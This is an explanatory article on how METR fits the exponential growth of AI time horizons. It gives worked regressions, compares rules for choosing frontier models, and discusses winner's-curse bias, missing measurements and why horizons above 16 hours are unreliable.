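# How the choice of frontier models and their dates affects the fitted growth of AI time horizons

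## How the time horizon trend is fitted

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Since March 2025 it has published a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of roughly an hour and a half. The horizons of the best models lie close to a straight line when plotted against the models' dates on a logarithmic vertical axis, which means that growth has been roughly exponential. People usually summarise this growth by its doubling time.

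The most often quoted doubling time is seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on the method, put it at 207 days for 2019 to 2025 and added that the pace may have picked up since 2024. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days for models from 2024 onwards, using a revised set of tasks. Horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year if they double every 207 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

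Both figures come from the same two-stage calculation. The first stage estimates one time horizon per model from thousands of task attempts, and the second fits a line to those horizons.

### From task attempts to one horizon

In the first stage, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the same tasks the models will face. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts (the average taken on a logarithmic scale, which suits times that spread over a wide range). The original suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Among the longest tasks is speeding up a trading simulation with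 custom GPU code, which takes eight hours. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

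Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, fitted separately for each model:

P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls around that point. Kwa and colleagues report that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If that factor is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and a model should succeed on roughly 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 35% of tasks twice as long.

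Tasks come in families of similar problems. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family does not dominate the result.

A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues credit o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes and also with successes on several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, at one point describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete, though it gives the correct procedure further down. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always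 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time humans take, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times less on tasks it gets right.

### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the model's date by ordinary least squares, the standard method for drawing a straight line through scattered points. With base-2 logarithms the line is

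log₂(h) = a + b · d

where d is the date in days. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible, and the solution for the slope is

b = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

with yᵢ for the log₂ horizon of model i, and d̄ and ȳ for the averages. A doubling of the horizon adds exactly 1 to log₂(h). The line climbs by b each day, so it needs 1/b days to climb by 1:

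doubling time = 1 / b

(With natural logarithms the formula becomes ln 2 / b. The answer is the same.)

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to log horizon, which corresponds to exponential growth, because it explained at least 96% of the variance in log horizon. Linear and hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself both fitted badly. They considered curves with more parameters but did not use them, because with so few models such curves would probably fit noise.

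Each model goes through more than a thousand runs in the first stage but contributes only one point to the trend. The 207-day doubling time rests on 12 frontier models spread over six years. Only seven of them date from 2024 or 2025, so Kwa and colleagues have low confidence in a trend fitted to those seven alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, had 13 frontier models, did not include o3, and found a doubling time of 212 days. The long-run figure changed little between versions because the model dates span six years.

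With a dozen points, it matters a good deal how they got onto the chart. Anyone who draws the line has to settle four things first:

1. Which models count as frontier: only those that beat every earlier horizon, or also those that came close?
2. What to do about gaps in coverage, since METR measures some models late and others never.
3. Which date each model gets. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first announced it, though the day of public access or the end of training would also be defensible.
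4. Which window of dates the fit covers, and above all where it starts.

The logistic curve settles none of these.

Errors in the slope compound over the length of a forecast. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by estimating when models will reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours), starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. That is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would grow by another 4.8 years.

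### A worked fit with six models

Six models from 2024 and early 2025 are enough to show the arithmetic. Their horizons are TH1 values in minutes, the first four from Kwa and colleagues and the last two from the TH1 column that METR published in January 2026. The dates match those in *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that tabulates METR's results.

| Model | Date | Days since 13 May 2024 | Horizon (min) | log₂ horizon | Horizon on the fitted line (min) |
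|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0 | 9.17 | 3.197 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 38 | 18.22 | 4.187 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 162 | 28.98 | 4.857 | 29.8 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 206 | 39.21 | 5.293 | 38.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 287 | 56 | 5.807 | 63.4 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 338 | 94 | 6.555 | 86.3 |

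The average date is day 171.8 and the average log₂ horizon is 4.983. For each model, subtract the averages and multiply the two differences. GPT-4o lies 171.8 days before the average date and 1.786 below the average log horizon, so its product is 306.9. The other five products are 106.4, 1.2, 10.6, 95.0 and 261.2, and all six add up to 781.3. The squared date differences add up to 89,577. Then:

b = 781.3 / 89,577 = 0.00872 doublings per day

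doubling time = 1 / 0.00872 ≈ 115 days

The intercept is 4.983 − 0.00872 × 171.8 = 3.484, which puts the line at 11.2 minutes on 13 May 2024. Growth at this rate is about ninefold a year. A cruder method, joining the first point to the last, gives a doubling time of 101 days. This is shorter than the fitted doubling time because GPT-4o is below the fitted line and o3 is above it, and the four models in between lower the fitted slope.

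The line explains 96% of the variance, but with only six points, its slope is still uncertain. The textbook 95% interval for the slope, which treats the scatter around the line as independent noise, corresponds to doubling times from about 90 to 158 days.

This is a teaching example, not METR's own fit. It starts in May 2024, which by itself favours a fast pace, and it omits o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists o1-preview with a TH1 horizon of 22.22 minutes. That was longer than the horizon of any earlier model in the table, so a strict rule of including every model that set a record would have included it. The omission makes little difference here because o1-preview lies about 5% below the fitted line, and adding it changes the doubling time by less than a day.

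Some of the inputs are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The paper's text gives o3 a time horizon of 110 minutes, while METR's later table gives 94. Using 110 shortens the doubling time to 109 days. Epoch AI dates o1 to 17 December, twelve days later than the table above. It also lists the GPT-4o version that METR tested as the one from November 2024, half a year after the launch date used here.

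### Why METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon

Each model's time horizon is quite uncertain. METR's 95% interval on TH1 runs from 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and from 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues report a relatively narrower interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way. They calculate it with a bootstrap, which draws 10,000 new samples of task families, tasks and runs from the existing ones and refits the trend to each sample.

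They argue that the slope of the fitted line is more certain than the individual time horizons because the errors in those horizons are correlated across models. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model does too well, and every horizon comes out too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises the whole line without changing its slope.

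In the six-model example, doubling all six horizons raises each log₂ value and their average by 1, so the differences from the average don't change and the doubling time is still 115 days. An error in o3's horizon alone does change the doubling time. With o3 at 48 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time becomes 144 days, and with o3 at 165 minutes it becomes 98 days. If errors were independent across models, a slope fitted to so few points would be of little use.

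Real errors fall between these two cases. Kwa and colleagues measured how much models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks after removing the effect of task length, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Much of the error therefore cancels, but much is also specific to each model. The bootstrap accounts for this mix in the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

The argument holds only if the shared error is about the same size for weak and strong models, which may not be true. METR times only successful human attempts, and on the longest tasks, often more than half of the attempts fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Since only the stronger models make much progress on long tasks, the error would lower the measured horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than measured.

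METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with time estimates from annotators, shows this more clearly. METR had people fix four of the bugs labelled as taking under 15 minutes. The typical time was 33 minutes, while the calculation had assumed 3.9 minutes based on the label. Labels on the harder bugs seemed about right. The mislabelled easy tasks lowered the horizons of weak models. Claude 3 Opus got a horizon of 0.83 minutes, compared with 6.42 on METR's own tasks, while o1's was slightly higher than on METR's tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues attribute at least part of that difference to the labels, which made the fitted line steeper even though they were the same for every model.

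The interval of 166 to 240 days doesn't account for the choice of models or their dates, because each of the 10,000 redraws of the tasks keeps the same 12 models on the same dates. A wrong date moves one point sideways while the others stay where they are, so the error doesn't cancel out. The same is true of the error from omitting a model, whether METR never tested it or an analyst judged it not quite frontier. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models in a separate check on their forecast of when horizons will reach a month. That check shows how much the result depends on having these particular models rather than similar ones, but it treats them as a random draw, and frontier models are selected by a rule.

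## Deciding which models count as frontier

There are at least four ways to decide which models belong on the frontier, and the fitted line means something different under each.

The strictest rule, the record rule, counts a model as frontier only if its time horizon exceeds that of every earlier model. A line fitted to these records shows how fast the best measured performance has grown, so it suits someone who wants to know when the first AI system will manage tasks of a given length. Epoch AI takes the same approach when it tracks the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

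A tolerance band also includes models that came close to the best horizon at the time, say within 10%, though the width of the band is arbitrary. The analyst is still asking the same question as before, but accepts that the measurements are too noisy to distinguish the best model from one just behind it.

A third option is to include each model that was its developer's best when it was released. This measures how fast the companies are improving, and a good model still counts if a competitor released a slightly better one a week earlier. The last option is to fit every measured model. The slope then describes how the average model METR chose to test improved over time, which is only loosely related to progress at the frontier.

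Some analysts also set an upper limit on the time horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits only frontier models and drops any with a horizon above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the selected models, so they don't include uncertainty about which models to select.

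### Which rule METR uses

Kwa and colleagues report measuring 12 frontier and 4 near-frontier models but do not explain how they told them apart. There is no definition on METR's live results page either. The best direct evidence of METR's classification comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, in which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth may soon level off. They took their data from eval-analysis-public, METR's public repository of data and analysis code. They report that METR labelled 15 of 28 models as state of the art (SoTA), and they list the 15.

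The list is almost exactly what the record rule would give. The table below shows the rule applied to the TH1 horizons of models released since 2023.

| Model | Release date | TH1 horizon (min) | Lead over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 | – |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 November 2023 | 8.56 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.17 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.22 | 99% |
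| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22.22 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 28.98 | 30% |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39.21 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 | 43% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 109 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 114 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 21% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 | 25% |
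| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 | 67% |

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also set records. Adding them to the nine models from GPT-4 to o3 gives 12, the same number as in the paper. The near-frontier models would then be Claude 3 Opus, o4-mini and two more versions of GPT-4, none of which set a record. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, succeeded on 23% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the suite, compared with 30% for the earlier November version of GPT-4.

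The later counts also match. In January 2026 METR reported that 17 of the 33 models in TH1 and 11 of the 14 in TH1.1 were SoTA. The 14 records in the table plus the three older ones make 17. METR did not re-run six of these on TH1.1 (the three older ones, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), which leaves 11.

The only mismatch is Claude Opus 4.1, which was a record according to the table but isn't on Ge and colleagues' list. The most likely explanation is that METR revised its estimate. METR first put Opus 4.1 at about 105 minutes in early September 2025, below Grok 4, but its later estimate of 114 minutes is above Grok 4. If METR applied the record rule to its current estimates each time, the revision would have added Opus 4.1 to the frontier months after its release.

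The fitted slope is another check, and it matches METR's for only one of two start dates. A least-squares line through the table's 14 models gives a doubling time of 165 days, the same as METR's TH1 figure for models since 2023. Fitting only the table's models from 2024 onward gives about 131 days, while METR reports 109, and the record rule doesn't explain the difference.

METR therefore very probably uses the record rule, at least in its recent work. This is inferred from counts and lists, which don't show whether the analysis code works out the label or someone assigns it by hand. The first version of the paper must have used a more lenient rule, because it had 13 frontier models without o3, and only 11 models had set a record by then. An appendix in the current version still reflects the earlier rule, counting Claude 3 Opus among the models in the main result.

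The share of SoTA models rose from about half in TH1 to nearly four fifths in TH1.1. METR says it re-ran only 14 models because some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR had therefore already filtered "all measured models" in TH1.1 for closeness to the frontier.

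### How thin the margins are

Claude Opus 4.1 held the time-horizon record for two days, from its release by Anthropic on 5 August 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. METR's update log lists both under 6 August, so anyone who took dates from the log could not tell which came first and would probably drop Opus 4.1 from the frontier.

Its time horizon was 114 minutes, five minutes longer than Grok 4's. With a typical success curve, that gap corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point in the success rate on tasks near the horizon. According to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks fall between one and four hours, the range that separated the leading models of 2025. With eight attempts at each task, one percentage point is roughly one extra success in 112 attempts.

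Measurement error could reverse the order of models with similar horizons. METR's intervals for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply an error of about 0.45 doublings (one standard deviation) in each model's horizon. Part of that error is common to all models and doesn't affect their order. If the common part makes the errors correlate at 0.38, the average correlation Kwa and colleagues found between models on the same tasks, then the difference between two models has an error of about 0.5 doublings. Opus 4.1 leads Grok 4 by 0.06 doublings, so the chance that Opus 4.1 was really the better model is about 55%. The chance is about 66% for Grok 4 over o3 and about 93% for o3 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are rough, and two closely related models probably share more of their error than an average pair does, which would make their order more reliable.

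The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions are even closer in TH1.1. METR puts the March 2023 version at 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9, and the November version at 3.6 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.5. The November version counts as a record by six seconds, compared with more than three minutes in TH1.

Horizons of this length also depend most on the choice of success curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 4-minute one. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better. It substantially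 changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

On a flat stretch, a slight improvement in ability produces a large increase in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A lead in minutes is therefore a poor measure of how much better one GPT-4-era model was than another.

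Uncertainty about whether a single model set a record may have little effect on the fitted slope. Leaving out Opus 4.1 changes the doubling time since 2023 by less than a day, because the model is so close to its neighbours in both date and horizon. The rule matters more when it adds or removes several models on the same side of the fitted line.

### The frontier at 80% success

Grok 4 led at 50% success but not at 80%. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, 20 minutes, until GPT-5 came out with one of 25 minutes. Grok 4 would therefore not count as a frontier model if the rule required a record 80% horizon.

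This can happen because METR fits a separate steepness β for each model. Setting the success probability to 0.8 in the logistic formula gives

80% horizon = h · e^(−1.386/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4 (the odds at 80% success). For o3, with horizons of 94 and 20 minutes, β comes out at 0.90. For Grok 4 to have had an 80% horizon below 20 minutes with a 50% horizon of 109, its β must have been under 0.82. The average is close to both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives it as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in the units used here. A small difference in steepness is thus enough to change the order.

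These differences may not be real. Nguyen and Fithian also tested a version of METR's method, first tried in a METR research note, in which all models share one steepness, β. It did better than the original on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared β, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a model that leads at one success rate leads at all of them. Some of the disagreement about Grok 4 may therefore be noise in the estimates of β. If the differences are real, though, which models count as frontier depends on how reliable they need to be.

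The long-run trend hardly notices. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%.

### Why records tend to be too high

The record rule selects models by their measured horizons, which depend partly on luck. A model that was lucky in the test is more likely to set a record than an equally good one that was unlucky, so records overstate the true frontier on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in experiments, explains mathematically that the expected value of the highest of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the highest true value. The bias grows with the number of close competitors, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes, and it fades when one candidate is far ahead of the rest.

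A bias affects the fitted doubling time only if its size changes over time, and there is reason to think that it has. Of the 15 SoTA models that Ge and colleagues list, three are from 2019 to 2022, two from 2023, five from 2024 and five from 2025. Several companies now release models of similar strength within weeks of each other, whereas METR's record for 2019 and 2020 contains only OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.

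Suppose the true frontier horizon doubles every 120 days. METR tests one model at the start and four equally good ones 360 days later, when the true horizon has grown by three doublings. The early model's measured horizon is as likely to be too high as too low. Only the highest of the four later measurements counts as the frontier, and the highest of four independent normal errors averages 1.03 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation is 0.45 doublings, the later record is too high by 0.46 doublings, or 38%, on average. Measured growth is then 3.46 doublings in 360 days, which gives a doubling time of 104 days instead of 120.

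METR's argument that models share much of their error applies here as well. A shared error raises the early record as much as the later one and gives none of the four later models an advantage over the others. Only the part of the error that differs between models can produce a lucky winner. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Later record too high by (doublings) | Apparent doubling time (days) |
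|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 104 |
| 0.38 | 0.36 | 107 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 114 |
| 1 | 0 | 120 |

Most of the bias remains at the correlation that Kwa and colleagues measured. The argument would be convincing if the correlation were nearer 0.9. That is possible for models that closely resemble each other, but nobody has shown it for models at or near the record.

Four equally good models is close to the worst case. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula that covers contenders with real differences. It deals with picking the best of several candidate changes to an AI system, but the statistics are the same. With K candidates, the best-measured one is overstated by

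(1 − r) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured values, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. If half of the variance among the four later models is real, the overstatement with independent errors falls from 0.46 to 0.33 doublings.

The same paper works out a case closer to the record rule, in which a candidate has to beat a fixed bar. A model whose true horizon is one standard deviation of measurement error below the standing record sets a new record 16% of the time. When it does, its measured horizon is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Each extra near-frontier release is another chance for measurement error to produce a false record.

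Growing measurement error would tilt the line in the same direction. In TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 11.5 times the lower end, compared with about 4 times for the first GPT-4, because TH1 had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. In TH1.1, the ratio is 4.3 for both models. This bias is therefore a bigger problem for TH1 trends that run to the end of 2025.

METR's move to TH1.1 gives a rough test of whether luck inflated the records. If it had inflated the recent ones, measuring them again should have lowered them. Instead, METR's estimates rose by 29% for o3, 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, which had not set a record, rose by 18%, within the same range. The records that fell were early ones, with the March version of GPT-4 down 35%, GPT-4o down about 45% and the November version of GPT-4 down 57%. If luck had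 inflated those early records, it would have made the trend look slower.

The test is weak because the two suites share most of their tasks, so some of the original luck carries over. METR also thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Still, the test does not support the idea that lucky records explain most of the recent speed. A bias of about a tenth in the doubling time, as in the example, would be hard to detect this way.

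### What near-frontier models do to the slope

The six-model example gave a doubling time of 115 days. Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024 with a TH1 horizon of 6.42 minutes, did not set a record because the November version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 8.56 minutes, but a wider rule for which models count as frontier would include it.

Its date is 70 days before the example's starting point, and its log₂ horizon is 2.683. With seven models the average date moves back to day 137.3 and the average log₂ horizon falls to 4.654. The sum of the products becomes 1,258 and the sum of the squared date differences 139,705. Then:

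b = 1,258 / 139,705 = 0.00900 doublings per day

doubling time = 1 / 0.00900 ≈ 111 days

Including Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model, makes progress look faster here. The six-model line, extended back to March 2024, is at 7.3 minutes, and Claude 3 Opus is about 12% below that. A low point near the start pulls the early end of the line down and makes it steeper.

A low point near the end has the opposite effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks after o3. Their TH1 horizons were 86 and 75 minutes, both below o3's 94. The next table adds these models to the original six in different combinations.

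| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| Original six | 115 |
| Six + Claude 3 Opus | 111 |
| Six + Claude Opus 4 | 121 |
| Six + Claude Opus 4 + Claude Sonnet 4 | 127 |
| Six + all three | 121 |

Using a tolerance band still leaves the choice of models arbitrary. Claude Opus 4 reached 91% of o3's horizon, so a 10% band includes it. Sonnet 4 reached 79.8%, so a 20% band just excludes it. Claude 3 Opus reached 75% of the November GPT-4's horizon, exactly on the edge of a 25% band. Small revisions to the horizons would change which models count as frontier, just as they do under the record rule.

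Counting every model that was its developer's best at release gives a doubling time close to the original. Restricted to OpenAI and Anthropic, and including o1-preview, this rule selects nine models from March 2024 to May 2025, with a doubling time of 116 days. The effects of the two runners-up, Claude 3 Opus early in the period and Claude Opus 4 late in it, nearly cancel out. Separate fits give doubling times of 101 days for OpenAI's four models and 125 days for Anthropic's five. These fits have too few points to establish that one company was improving faster, and they cover slightly different dates.

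### Whether to fit every model

There is a good statistical case for fitting all measured models. No model is included because of a lucky score, so the winner's curse disappears. The fit also uses more points (33 instead of 17 in TH1), so each one has less influence, and there is no need to decide whether a six-second lead is enough to count a model as frontier.

The mix of models that METR tests has changed. Its oldest measurements are of the leading models of their day. During 2025, according to its update log, METR added DeepSeek and Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, several of which were cheap or openly available alternatives to the leading systems. These weaker models are concentrated at the late end of the chart, where low points flatten the fitted line. A slowdown in the all-model trend could therefore mean only that METR had started to test a wider range of models. METR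 also says that it sometimes evaluates a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity, and it has never measured some leading models.

The record rule is the better default for questions about the frontier, even though it probably makes recent growth look somewhat too fast. A fit that includes near-frontier models is a useful check, because late runners-up make growth look slower. In the small example, the doubling time is 115 days for the records alone and 127 days with both May 2025 models added, a difference of about a tenth.

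A cleaner solution would be to choose the models before seeing their horizons, for example by taking the model each leading developer presents as its most capable general model. Luck in METR's tests then could not affect which models enter the fit. But developers don't always say which model is their most capable, and METR would have to test every chosen model, including those that looked unlikely to set a record.

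## Handling models that were not measured or cannot be measured well

A model can be on the frontier only if METR has measured it, and METR does not measure every leading model. METR warns on its results page that its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models. As of 2 September 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent models without a time horizon. It had last added a model on 8 May, so anything released over the summer was missing too.

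METR has not measured some models, mainly because its capacity is limited. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one or two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. For an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting provider that keeps no data, since most of its tasks are private. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

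METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. The first condition excludes models that companies use internally, and including these can change the estimated pace of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The second condition makes the gaps non-random, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure and so are more likely to be missing.

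Leaving out a model hardly changes the fitted slope if the model lies on the trend line, but leaving out a recent one well above the line makes growth look slower. Under the record rule, a gap can also make it easier for later models to count as records. If GPT-5.5 had a longer horizon than any earlier model, leaving it out would mean that the next model METR measured only had to beat older, weaker ones.

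Some models are missing from the data only temporarily. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR didn't add it until 4 February 2026, so the 89-day doubling time METR published in January was fitted without it.

An analyst could fill a gap by converting the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of this kind greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His objection concerns what a horizon means outside METR's tests. A separate problem for the trend is that the conversion relies on models METR has already measured, so a converted value mostly repeats their pattern and adds little new evidence.

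### Joining old and new measurements

When METR changed its tasks for TH1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. The models it left out include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

Without the three old models, the TH1.1 trend starts in March 2023. To cover the full period, METR fits a stitched trend that uses TH1 values for those three models and TH1.1 values for the rest.

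| Models from | Doubling time on TH1 (days) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 | 196.5 (stitched) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The near-identical figures in the first row are weak evidence that the change of tasks made no difference. Both fits use the same three values for old models, which strongly affect the slope because those models are much older than the rest. If their horizons had fallen on TH1.1 about as much as those of the two GPT-4 versions, the stitched doubling time would be roughly 175 to 185 days. That may overstate the effect, because all the new tasks come from HCAST, and GPT-2's two-second horizon depends on tasks much shorter than most of those.

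The two halves of the stitched trend also differ in the software METR used to run the tests. The old values come from Vivaria, METR's own system, and most of the new ones come from Inspect, a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute. On the same TH1 tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. The newer half still includes some Vivaria results, because METR ran o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria before those models became unavailable.

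The comparison from 2023 onwards is more informative because METR has results from both suites. Three recent record models are missing from TH1.1, but leaving them out makes almost no difference. A line through the TH1 values of the 11 remaining record models gives a doubling time of 164 days, so nearly all of the drop to 131 days comes from the new measurements.

TH1.1 has no long-run doubling time of its own, so it is easy to overstate the recent speedup. Comparing the stitched trend's 196 days with TH1.1's 89 suggests that growth became 2.2 times as fast. Within TH1, the doubling time fell from 196 days to 109, a ratio of 1.8.

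Mixing TH1 and TH1.1 values can also change which of two models ranks higher. Grok 4's TH1 horizon of 109 minutes is below o3's TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes, but when METR measured both models on TH1, Grok 4's horizon was 15 minutes longer.

### Why very long horizons are unreliable

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the suite contains both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The suite has few tasks left that the strongest models usually fail. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), published soon after TH1.1 came out, already described the suite as nearly saturated. Since 8 May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

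METR added the notice along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, METR put the model's horizon at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Measurements become imprecise well before horizons reach 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR staff warned on Twitter against taking such results at face value, and that one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy the measurement is.

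In March 2026 METR published a note on how much such values depend on the analysis. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. In the original data, its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallow, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to correct the fit.

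The note also recalculated the horizon using only METR's private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, so a handful of tasks can evidently change a horizon by nearly five hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

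Errors in the task lengths are another likely source of bias. When METR's staff estimate a task's length instead of timing people, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, which inflates the horizons of models that complete those tasks. The note suggests that correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though the size of the correction is very uncertain.

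Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every success curve too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend steeper. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. METR had calculated the 89-day doubling time before this correction.

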